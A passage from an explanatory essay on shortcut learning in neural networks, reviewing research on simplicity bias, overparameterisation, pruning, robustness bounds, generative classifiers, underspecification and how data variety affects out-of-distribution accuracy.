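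A network with five hidden units contains five subnetworks of four units, and a network with eight contains 70. If each subnetwork were an independent attempt that failed nine times in ten, all 70 would fail only about once in 1,600 runs. In the experiments, failures became rarer as networks got wider, but far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. When the researchers took starting parameters from which four units had learned the task perfectly and added one unit with random parameters, the larger network succeeded only about 65% of the time. Subnetworks share units and affect each other's training, so they are not independent attempts.

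Martinelli and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. Gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the parameters raises the loss. An extra unit gives the parameters new directions to move in, and one of them may lower the loss. They argue that bad minima also become rarer relative to good ones as networks get wider, the opposite of what we would expect from the counting argument.

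However, a bad minimum in this work is one with a high training loss. A network that uses grass to recognise cows and memorises the exceptions can have a training loss near zero, so its solution would not count as bad. This work helps explain why large networks fit their training data easily, but it doesn't show whether they rely on a shortcut to do so.

### When the preferred solution is the shortcut

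A preference for simple functions protects against memorising, which is complicated, but not against a simple shortcut such as "grass means cow". Suppose the grass rule has a prior weight of 1/2 and the shape rule, which takes longer to describe, has a weight of about one in a million. The grass rule is wrong on 4% of the 1,000 cow photographs and the shape rule is never wrong, yet the bound guarantees an error of at most 8.3% for grass and 9.2% for shape. A learner that chose the rule with the better guarantee would therefore choose grass. With 10,000 photographs the guarantees are 5.4% and 2.9%, so it would switch to shape. But if the source contained no exceptions to the grass rule, that rule would have the better guarantee at any number of photographs.

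Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that real training can favour simple cues much more strongly than this. They built datasets where they could measure each cue's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two classes. A simple cue needs one cut, because one class has low values and the other has high values. A complex cue needs four, because the classes alternate in five bands.

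In one dataset, a single simple cue and 49 complex ones each predicted the class perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values between examples so that it no longer carried any information. Shuffling all 49 complex cues had no effect on the network's answers, while shuffling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex cues, so the number of cues of each kind did not decide which kind these networks used. The networks learned the complex cues with perfect accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

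They found the same pattern in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when a complex one is more accurate. Shah and colleagues made another dataset in which the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while complex cues with seven bands were always right. The networks scored 98% to 99.9% on the training data but only 94% to 95% on new examples, and shuffling the simple cue again reduced their accuracy to chance. This looks like the grass rule with memorised exceptions. Tuning the learning rate, weight decay and other training settings did not fix the problem. Shah and colleagues also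 proved for a simplified dataset that networks with one hidden layer come to rely on the simple cue, even when overparameterised.

These datasets are artificial, and natural images rarely divide so neatly into separate cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early evidence for such an extreme bias relies on semi-synthetic data because features are hard to define in other data.

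Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared an artificial dataset with photographs of faces. The artificial images showed symbols that differed in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In training, all four cues always pointed to the same one of three labels, so a network could use any of them. The researchers trained three types of network ten times each, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. All three types relied on colour, and their answers matched it nearly 100% of the time. For two of the three types, the answers matched each of the other cues only a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on scale instead.

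The preference was weaker for faces. Networks that could use ethnicity, gender or age tended to rely most on ethnicity and least on age, but no cue fully accounted for their answers. The order of preference was still consistent, but real photographs may produce a less extreme bias than symbols.

Scimeca and colleagues also studied where these solutions lie in parameter space. They took networks that classified symbols by shape, scale or orientation, randomly changed their parameters, and retrained them on images where all the cues agreed. The larger the change, the more often the retrained networks used colour. Networks that began with colour still used it after large changes. The researchers then traced a path through parameter space from a colour solution to an orientation solution, keeping the training loss near zero throughout. Networks along most of the path used colour, and the switch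 to orientation came only near the end.

Their explanation is that more parameter settings implement simple cues than complex ones. They estimated the complexity of each cue by the size of the smallest network that could learn it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The number of settings that implement a given function does influence what training finds, but this is different from the number of spurious functions. The abundance of settings for simple functions, which helps networks avoid memorising, can therefore also lead them to a shortcut.

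Besides simplicity, a cue's availability also affects which solution a network prefers. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) defines availability as how easily a network can extract a cue from the input, and separates it from how well the cue predicts the label. The experiments used generated datasets of 3,200 training examples, with two cues hidden in 100 input numbers. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut predicted it 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

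They repeated the test with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, using the colour of each shape as a cue. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour as the circle got larger relative to the square. At a size ratio of four to one, it relied more on the circle's colour even when the square's colour was the better predictor. Neither shape's colour is simpler than the other's, so this preference must come from how much of the picture each shape fills. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

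## Does a larger network rely on shortcuts more, and would a smaller one rely on them less?

A larger network has more room to memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, but it also has more room to represent the core feature. In experiments that vary the network but not the data, either effect can be stronger. Which one is stronger depends mainly on how much weight training gives to the exceptions and on whether the network starts from pretrained parameters.

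### Large networks that memorise the exceptions

The best-known evidence that larger networks rely on shortcuts more comes from experiments on two image datasets by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few of the men are blond. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Images that contradict the shortcut are rare in both datasets. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images in CelebA, and 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 in Waterbirds.

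Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which such small groups hardly affect. Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the loss so that each combination of label and cue, such as blond men, counted equally regardless of its size. For CelebA they varied the width of a standard image classifier. For Waterbirds they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, took between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, known as random features, and trained only a simple classifier on them.

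| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest width | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit every training image | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit every training image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, improved with size on both datasets.

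To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples in which the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and was easier to read than the core feature. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at around 55%. Extra parameters did no harm when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or when the shortcut matched the label only half the time.

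Their explanation is that large models tend to learn the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the cow example, suppose a network always detects grass correctly but identifies the animal's shape correctly in only 90% of the photographs, because some animals are partly hidden. The table compares the rule based on grass with the rule based on shape. In the last row, the developer has discarded photographs until only 20 remain for each combination of animal and background.

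| Measure | Grass rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, ordinary loss | 4% | 10% |
| Training error, reweighted loss | 50% | 10% |
| Left to memorise, all 1,000 photographs | 40 | 100 |
| Left to memorise, balanced set of 80 | 40 | 8 |

A network too small to memorise individual photographs can only learn the rule with the lower training error, which is grass under the ordinary loss and shape under the reweighted loss. A large network can reach zero error with either rule by memorising the photographs that rule gets wrong. The grass rule leaves fewer photographs to memorise, with or without reweighting.

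Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models, where each memorised example adds to the norm of the solution. The squared norm need only grow with the number of exceptions if the solution uses the shortcut, but it grows with the whole training set if the solution uses only the core feature. In a setting with a very clean shortcut and one exception in about 2,000 examples, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a model without the extra parameters misclassifies less than a quarter. Reweighting the examples has no effect on the large model because training ends at the same solution whatever the weights.

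This mechanism is a better argument than counting solutions for the claim that joint scaling preserves shortcuts. If the developer collected ten times as many photographs from the same source and enlarged the network to match, each rule would leave ten times as many photographs to memorise, so the network would still rely on grass. But the mechanism also depends on how well the network detects the core feature, which may improve with scale.

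Throwing away data worked much better than reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA's images. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network, and its average error was about the same (11.1% and 11.3%, respectively). On balanced data, larger models did better on both measures. Strong weight decay also helped large reweighted models by preventing them from fitting every example, but among reweighted models on CelebA, a small one still had the lowest worst-group error.

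### Ordinary training and pretraining

Developers often don't know which shortcuts their data contain, so they cannot reweight or balance the groups. In that situation, Sagawa and colleagues found no advantage in smaller models. With the ordinary loss, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every size and about 44% on Waterbirds. We would expect this from the cow example, because relying on grass gives the lower training error and also leaves less to memorise.

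Pham and colleagues tested ordinary training more widely, using several families of image classifier and the language model BERT. They trained some networks from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already been trained on a different dataset. In their language task, MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" appear more often in contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

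For networks trained from scratch, worst-group error stayed about the same at every size. For pretrained networks, it fell as size increased on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but barely changed on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

The two studies are consistent. Larger networks did worse under reweighting, which Pham and colleagues did not use, and both teams found that size does no harm under ordinary training. Pretraining explains less of the difference than it might seem to, because Sagawa and colleagues also used a pretrained network for Waterbirds, though they kept it fixed and enlarged only the classifier on top. When Pham and colleagues repeated that set-up with the ordinary loss, worst-group error stayed around 50% once there were more than 1,000 features. It fell when they enlarged the pretrained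 network itself.

Pham and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Larger pretrained networks may identify the core feature more accurately. If a network identified shape correctly in 98% of the cow photographs, the shape rule would leave only 20 photographs to memorise, compared with 40 for the grass rule, and both small and large networks would switch to preferring shape. Pretraining also adds data, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

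The training method matters more than size in these experiments. Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA with ordinary training. They cite 84.6% and 88.3% from earlier work that directly minimised the worst group's loss, with heavy regularisation. That method requires a label for the shortcut on every training example.

Average loss gives a developer little reason to look for such a method. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical study of ordinary training, proves that reliance on a spurious cue can trade off against test loss, so some reliance may improve in-distribution performance.

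### Why a smaller network may keep the shortcut

Shrinking a network helps only if it can still represent the core feature when it is too small to memorise the exceptions. The smallest CelebA network still recognised hair colour well enough to benefit from reweighting. On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 random features, and models with fewer did worse on the rare groups. Very small random-feature models also failed on the generated data, but linear models given the core feature directly did well without extra parameters.

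Shortcuts are often simpler than core features, so smaller networks can usually still learn them. By Scimeca and colleagues' estimates, for example, a network with 5,000 parameters could learn colour but not shape. A network large enough to learn shape might also be large enough to memorise a few dozen exceptions where colour gives the wrong answer, in which case no network size would guarantee the use of shape. Larger datasets make such memorisation less likely because they contain more exceptions.

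A small network is also less accurate on average. The smallest reweighted CelebA network had an average error of 11.3%, compared with 4.6% for the best large network with ordinary training. Part of that difference comes from the reweighting, since the large network trained on balanced data did no better on average than the small one.

Pruning removes parameters from a network, so it offers another test. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that pruned networks had nearly the same overall accuracy as full ones but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues used the CelebA hair task to examine which groups lose accuracy. They removed 95% of a network's weights in stages during training, and overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%.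 The table shows how errors changed within each group, with the pruned figures calculated from the relative changes they report.

| Error | Full network | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men labelled not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women labelled not blond | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Other men labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Other women labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves overall accuracy at the expense of rare groups. They emphasise the last two rows, where the share of non-blond people labelled blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women in relative terms. But a network that relied more on gender would label fewer men blond. The errors that match the shortcut are blond men labelled non-blond, shown in the first row. These rose by about 5 percentage points, less than the 8-point rise for blond women. Pruning mostly made the network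 worse at recognising blond hair, the rarer label. If removing parameters eliminated the shortcut, the error on blond men should have fallen.

These losses also depend on how the developer prunes. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces them to differences between groups in gradient size and loss-function curvature, and presents a retraining method that largely corrects them.

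### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Another reason not to shrink a network comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, who proved the result on robust memorising that Quanta Magazine described. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If a network with p parameters closely fits n noisy examples of d numbers each, then, leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of the noise level,

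Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

Keeping the constant near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. With only 60,000 parameters, one per image, the bound on the Lipschitz constant would be 28 times as high.

Much like the Occam bound, the proof counts the functions that fit the data. On high-dimensional inputs, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to fit random labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A smooth fit is therefore likely only if there are enough functions to choose from, and the logarithm of the number of available functions grows roughly in proportion to p.

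The theorem has several assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them is almost always close to its average, as it is for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A mixture of such sources also qualifies.
- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.

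Real images fit these assumptions only loosely. Bubeck and Sellke call their application to MNIST "highly speculative" and suggest replacing the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since most arrangements of pixels don't look like digits. That lowers the estimate from 47 million parameters to between 1 and 10 million. They compare this with another team's experiments on networks trained to withstand small changes to the digits. Accuracy on altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The estimate is rough, but it is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example.

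Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound of √(n/p) for any inputs from a bounded region. This bound is weaker, so it no longer requires d parameters for each example. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) keeps the original rate for some less concentrated inputs and for some inputs that depend on each other. Peter also notes that having enough parameters does not guarantee smoothness. In one line of work, models built on random features stayed sensitive to small changes at every size.

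A smooth network can still rely on shortcuts. The grass rule is smooth, for example, because changing a few pixels barely affects the amount of green in a photograph. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness seems like a prerequisite for generalisation, but robustness alone is not enough to make a network rely mainly on shape. Joint scaling also doesn't improve the bound, because nd/p stays the same when examples and parameters grow in a fixed ratio.

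### When rare exceptions help a larger network

Balancing the data is not always the best remedy for a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small Transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the networks on 2,048 examples where it was always wrong. The table shows in how many of 30 training runs the network classified every test example correctly at some point. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different positions in the input.

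| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | Right in 70% | Right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

Making counterexamples rarer helped the two-layer networks and hurt most of the one-layer ones. At 70% and 90%, the one-layer networks typically learned the shortcut and kept it for all 15,000 passes through the data. This fits the underfitting reply, since the smaller networks learned the easier rule. But at 50%, the smallest network succeeded more often than any other, so more capacity did not always help.

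Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut has to saturate before a network can learn the correct rule. Once the network gets the easy examples right with high confidence, their loss is close to zero and they stop influencing training. The counterexamples then produce most of the gradient, about 9 to 17 times as much as the easy examples in the networks Chou and Hoang measured at 90%. They propose that a network with enough capacity can use this signal to reorganise itself around the correct rule, while a smaller one keeps relying on the shortcut.

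They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A run counted as a success even if the network later lost the rule. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 largest networks reached a perfect score at 90%, but only six kept it. The pattern also held for a shortcut based on the first number, but the advantage of two layers over one reversed in a variant with three possible answers.

The result doesn't refute Sagawa and colleagues' memorisation account. The correct rule in this task is never wrong, so a network that learns it has nothing to memorise at any ratio. When the shortcut is right only half the time, it is no better than guessing, so networks that failed there were failing to learn a difficult rule rather than relying on a useful shortcut.

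### Training a network to model the whole input

The training objective can also change whether extra parameters help. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier estimates how probable the input is under each label, then combines this with how common each label is to pick the most likely one. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five datasets and compared their accuracy on the worst-performing group, on data from a new source, or on both.

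| Dataset and task | Ordinary | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, bird type | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| FMoW, satellite images | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. An ordinary classifier can bring its loss on most cow photographs close to zero by detecting grass. Those photographs then barely change its parameters, and it can memorise the exceptions. A generative classifier has to predict the whole photograph, and detecting grass gives it little help in predicting the pixels that make up the animal. It can therefore still lower its loss by learning about shape, even on photographs where grass is enough to predict the label.

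Their measurements on CivilComments support this. In the generative classifier, the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut rose slightly over training. In the ordinary one it soon vanished, which is the same saturation that Chou and Hoang describe, but here the classifier seems to end up memorising the exceptions instead of learning the right rule. The method works only if the model predicts the text from the label. Training an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters.

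A generative classifier still has to weigh the cues it has learned. Suppose it has learned that 4% of cows and 96% of other animals are not on grass, and that it identifies shape correctly 99% of the time. If the two cues are independent for a given label, then for a cow on a beach it compares 0.04 × 0.99 with 0.96 × 0.01, which gives odds of about four to one for "cow". If it identified shape correctly only 90% of the time, it would compare 0.04 × 0.9 with 0.96 × 0.1 and misclassify the cow.

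An ordinary classifier could learn the same weights, but it may need far more data. On generated data with a reliable core feature, Li and colleagues found that a simple generative model almost ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while an ordinary linear classifier relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. When they made the core feature much noisier, the generative model did worse than the linear classifier, both in-distribution and on the examples where the shortcut failed.

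Making ordinary classifiers larger helped little in these experiments. Increasing depth from 50 to 152 layers did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW the improvement stopped at 101 layers. Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. On Camelyon17, however, a generative classifier 5.5 times as large did significantly worse on slides from the new hospital. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited training data, a problem that extra parameters alone cannot fix.

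## Which shortcuts does more data remove, and which does it leave?

More data can remove a shortcut only if it includes counterexamples, such as a cow on a beach for a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them. The benefit of a bigger dataset therefore depends on how often the shortcut fails in the source the data comes from.

| How often the source breaks the shortcut | Expected counterexamples in 1,000 photographs | In 1 million |
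|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| In 4% of photographs | 40 | 40,000 |
| In one photograph in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

If a data source contains no exceptions to the shortcut, the developer has to find counterexamples elsewhere. If exceptions are very rare, dataset size matters a great deal. At a rate of one in 100,000, a set of 1,000 photographs has a 99% chance of containing no exceptions, while a set of one million almost certainly contains some. But ten exceptions in a million are still easy to memorise and barely affect the average loss. If 4% of photographs are exceptions, even the smaller set has about 40 counterexamples, yet networks often keep using the shortcut.

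### Why a partly reliable cue survives

Some explanations for why networks rely on shortcuts assume that the core feature is noisy or harder to learn than the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where neither is true. In these tasks, the core feature always predicts the label and a simple linear boundary separates the classes, while the shortcut is only partly reliable. Their theory covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features.

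The simplest such task has four kinds of example: cows and camels, each on grass or sand. All cows have the same value of the core feature, and all camels have the opposite. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that put every example at least a distance of 1 on the correct side of the boundary. In this task it ignores the background, even if nearly all the cows are on grass. But a max-margin classifier trained on handwritten digits with an added colour cue did rely on colour.

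The difference is that real digits vary. As the training set grows, a classifier that uses only the core feature needs larger weights to fit it, perhaps because bigger sets contain more unusual examples. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and the core feature mainly for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the norm of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the norm needed to fit every example, using the core feature alone in both cases. If the shortcut has a value of +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

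1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is close to 1, w is close to zero and the shortcut has almost no effect on the classifier, but when r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

Whether more data changes r depends on where the data come from. If the required norm grew with the square root of the number of examples, r would depend only on the share of exceptions. For the cow photographs, r would be √0.04, or 0.2, no matter how many the developer collected from the same source. Raising the share of exceptions would increase r and make the shortcut less attractive.

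Even when the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, gradient descent takes a long time to reach that classifier. In the four-point task, all examples have about the same influence at first. If the background agrees with the label 96% of the time, its weight initially grows 0.92 times as fast as the core feature's, because 96% of examples push it up and 4% push it down. The gradients then shrink as the classifier improves, which slows the correction of this early reliance on the background. The shortcut's influence relative to the core feature falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving its value at step 1,000 would take until step 1,000,000.

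Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. To test its effect on neural networks, they began with equal numbers of examples that agreed and disagreed with the shortcut, then copied the ones that agreed until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies don't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding data can therefore strengthen a shortcut even when no counterexamples are removed.

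### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When exceptions are missing or too rare to affect the test score, the data don't determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on in-distribution tests. They distinguish this from cases where using the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy. For instance, if a doctor's ink mark beside a suspicious skin lesion carries information that the rest of the image lacks, a model has to use the mark to predict the training labels as well as possible. When training is underspecified, models trained in the same way can have different defects.

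To measure this, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on the much larger JFT-300M dataset. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

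| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT, the larger model with more training data, did far better than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its copies still did not behave alike. Variation between copies fell on pixelated photographs but rose on photographs with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% for two copies of BiT. The BiT figures may understate how much copies can differ, because all 30 started from the same pretrained network.

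D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in how strongly language models relied on gender stereotypes. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5% for all 100 models. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer could not have told from accuracy alone which models relied most on stereotypes.

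### A toy model of rare exceptions

Whether joint scaling eventually exposes every shortcut depends on how many there are and how rare their exceptions become. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Rank the shortcuts from the most to the least frequently broken, and suppose that a fraction 0.01/k² of training examples break shortcut k. The first is wrong on 1% of examples, the tenth on 0.01% and the hundredth on one in a million. With D examples, the expected number of counterexamples to shortcut k is

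0.01 × D/k²

The expected number of counterexamples to the kth shortcut is at least 1 when k is at most 0.1√D, where D is the number of examples. A million examples are therefore expected to include at least one counterexample to each of the first 100 shortcuts. With a hundred million examples, the same is true of the first 1,000, so a hundred times as much data covers only ten times as many shortcuts.

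Now suppose the network grows in proportion to the data. The table compares two possibilities. In the first, a network trained on a million examples can represent 200 shortcuts, and this number grows in proportion to the network's size. In the second, only 500 shortcuts exist, and a network of any size can represent them all.

| Training examples | Shortcuts exposed | Left, if the number grows with the network | Left, if there are only 500 |
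|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 19,000 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1,990,000 | 0 |

Joint scaling falls further and further behind in the first case. In the second, 25 million examples are enough to expose every shortcut.

The result also depends on how quickly exceptions become rarer. If the fraction were 0.01/k instead of 0.01/k², a hundred times as much data would expose a hundred times as many shortcuts, so the data would keep pace with the network. The network could also memorise a single counterexample and keep the shortcut. If removing a shortcut took 100 counterexamples, then with the fraction at 0.01/k², a million examples would remove only the first ten shortcuts and a hundred million would remove the first 100.

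We could hardly tell which case we are in from in-distribution error. Even if a network used every shortcut that the data had not exposed, those shortcuts would mislead it on at most about one example in 10,000 after training on a million examples, and one in 100,000 after training on a hundred million. In-distribution error could therefore keep falling while the number of remaining shortcuts grew from 100 to 19,000. We could tell the difference by testing the network on data from a new source where those shortcuts often failed.

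Researchers would need to search each model afresh, with the same effort, to tell whether the number of shortcuts is bounded or grows with the network. If it is bounded, searches of larger models should find fewer and fewer shortcuts, but if it grows, larger models should rely on cues that smaller ones could not use. Testing models on a fixed list of known shortcuts would not distinguish these cases, because larger models would improve on the list either way. It would also help to measure how often training data contradict known shortcuts, from the most common exceptions to the rarest.

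Neither case is likely to be exactly right. Cues can be combined, so the number of possible shortcuts is enormous, as the example with red pixels showed. But shortcuts that only a large network can represent are probably complicated, and training tends to favour simpler rules.

### More of the same, or more variety

Adding data from a new source may break shortcuts that data from the old source never did. The best-known evidence for this comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in nearly the same way, while CLIP models lose about six. CLIP therefore has effective robustness, which means its out-of-distribution accuracy is higher than expected from its in-distribution accuracy. For example, if ordinary classifiers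 with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy scores 69%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is six points.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested several possible causes of CLIP's robustness. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the captions and another on class labels for the same photographs. The captions made no difference to effective robustness. They also took a more varied set of 15 million Flickr images and replaced the captions with class labels found by simple word matching. A model trained on these labels matched CLIP's performance. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of the robustness.

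More data from the same source improves out-of-distribution accuracy, but only by about as much as the in-distribution improvement predicts. Fang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which researchers trained models on random subsets of a dataset. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts.

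The case for variety is strong but incomplete. The caption-trained models scored at most 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison covers only fairly weak models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Fang and colleagues also did not count counterexamples to particular shortcuts, so the claim that variety helps by supplying them is an inference.

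Large web datasets are varied, but they cover some things far better than others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of animal or activity, appeared in five image-caption datasets, and compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of examples by about the same factor. The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, and when they used entirely synthetic data.

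More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, with correlations between datasets ranging from 0.63 to 0.97, so another crawl of the web would probably have many of the same gaps. As a made-up example, suppose accuracy rises eight points for every tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. A concept with 100,000 examples would then be 24 points ahead of one with 100. If the dataset grew tenfold in the same proportions, both would gain eight points, and the gap would stay the same until the common concept approached 100%.

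This result shows that rare concepts take a lot of data to learn when developers collect everything in proportion. Gary Marcus, in *Breaking news*, a post about the result, takes it as evidence that scaling will never produce general AI, writing that "there will never be enough data; there will always be outliers." But developers can also look specifically for examples of rare concepts, which raises their frequency without enlarging the rest of the dataset. Larger models also did relatively well on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest, and accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the high-capacity models, however, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose.

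Sometimes more training data does not reduce OOD error. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports such cases and offers a geometric explanation. It defines an example as OOD if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that no weighted average of training examples can produce it. Its error bound gives a guarantee only inside the hull. This is a useful warning about gaps in training data, but being outside the hull is a poor predictor of which examples a network will get wrong. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that most ordinary test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are well outside the hull of their training sets, and networks classify most of those images correctly.

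### New combinations of familiar parts

No dataset can include every object in every setting, so a network has to handle combinations that are not in its training data, an ability called compositional generalisation. For example, a network trained on images of brown cows on grass and white sheep on beaches should be able to recognise a brown cow on a beach.

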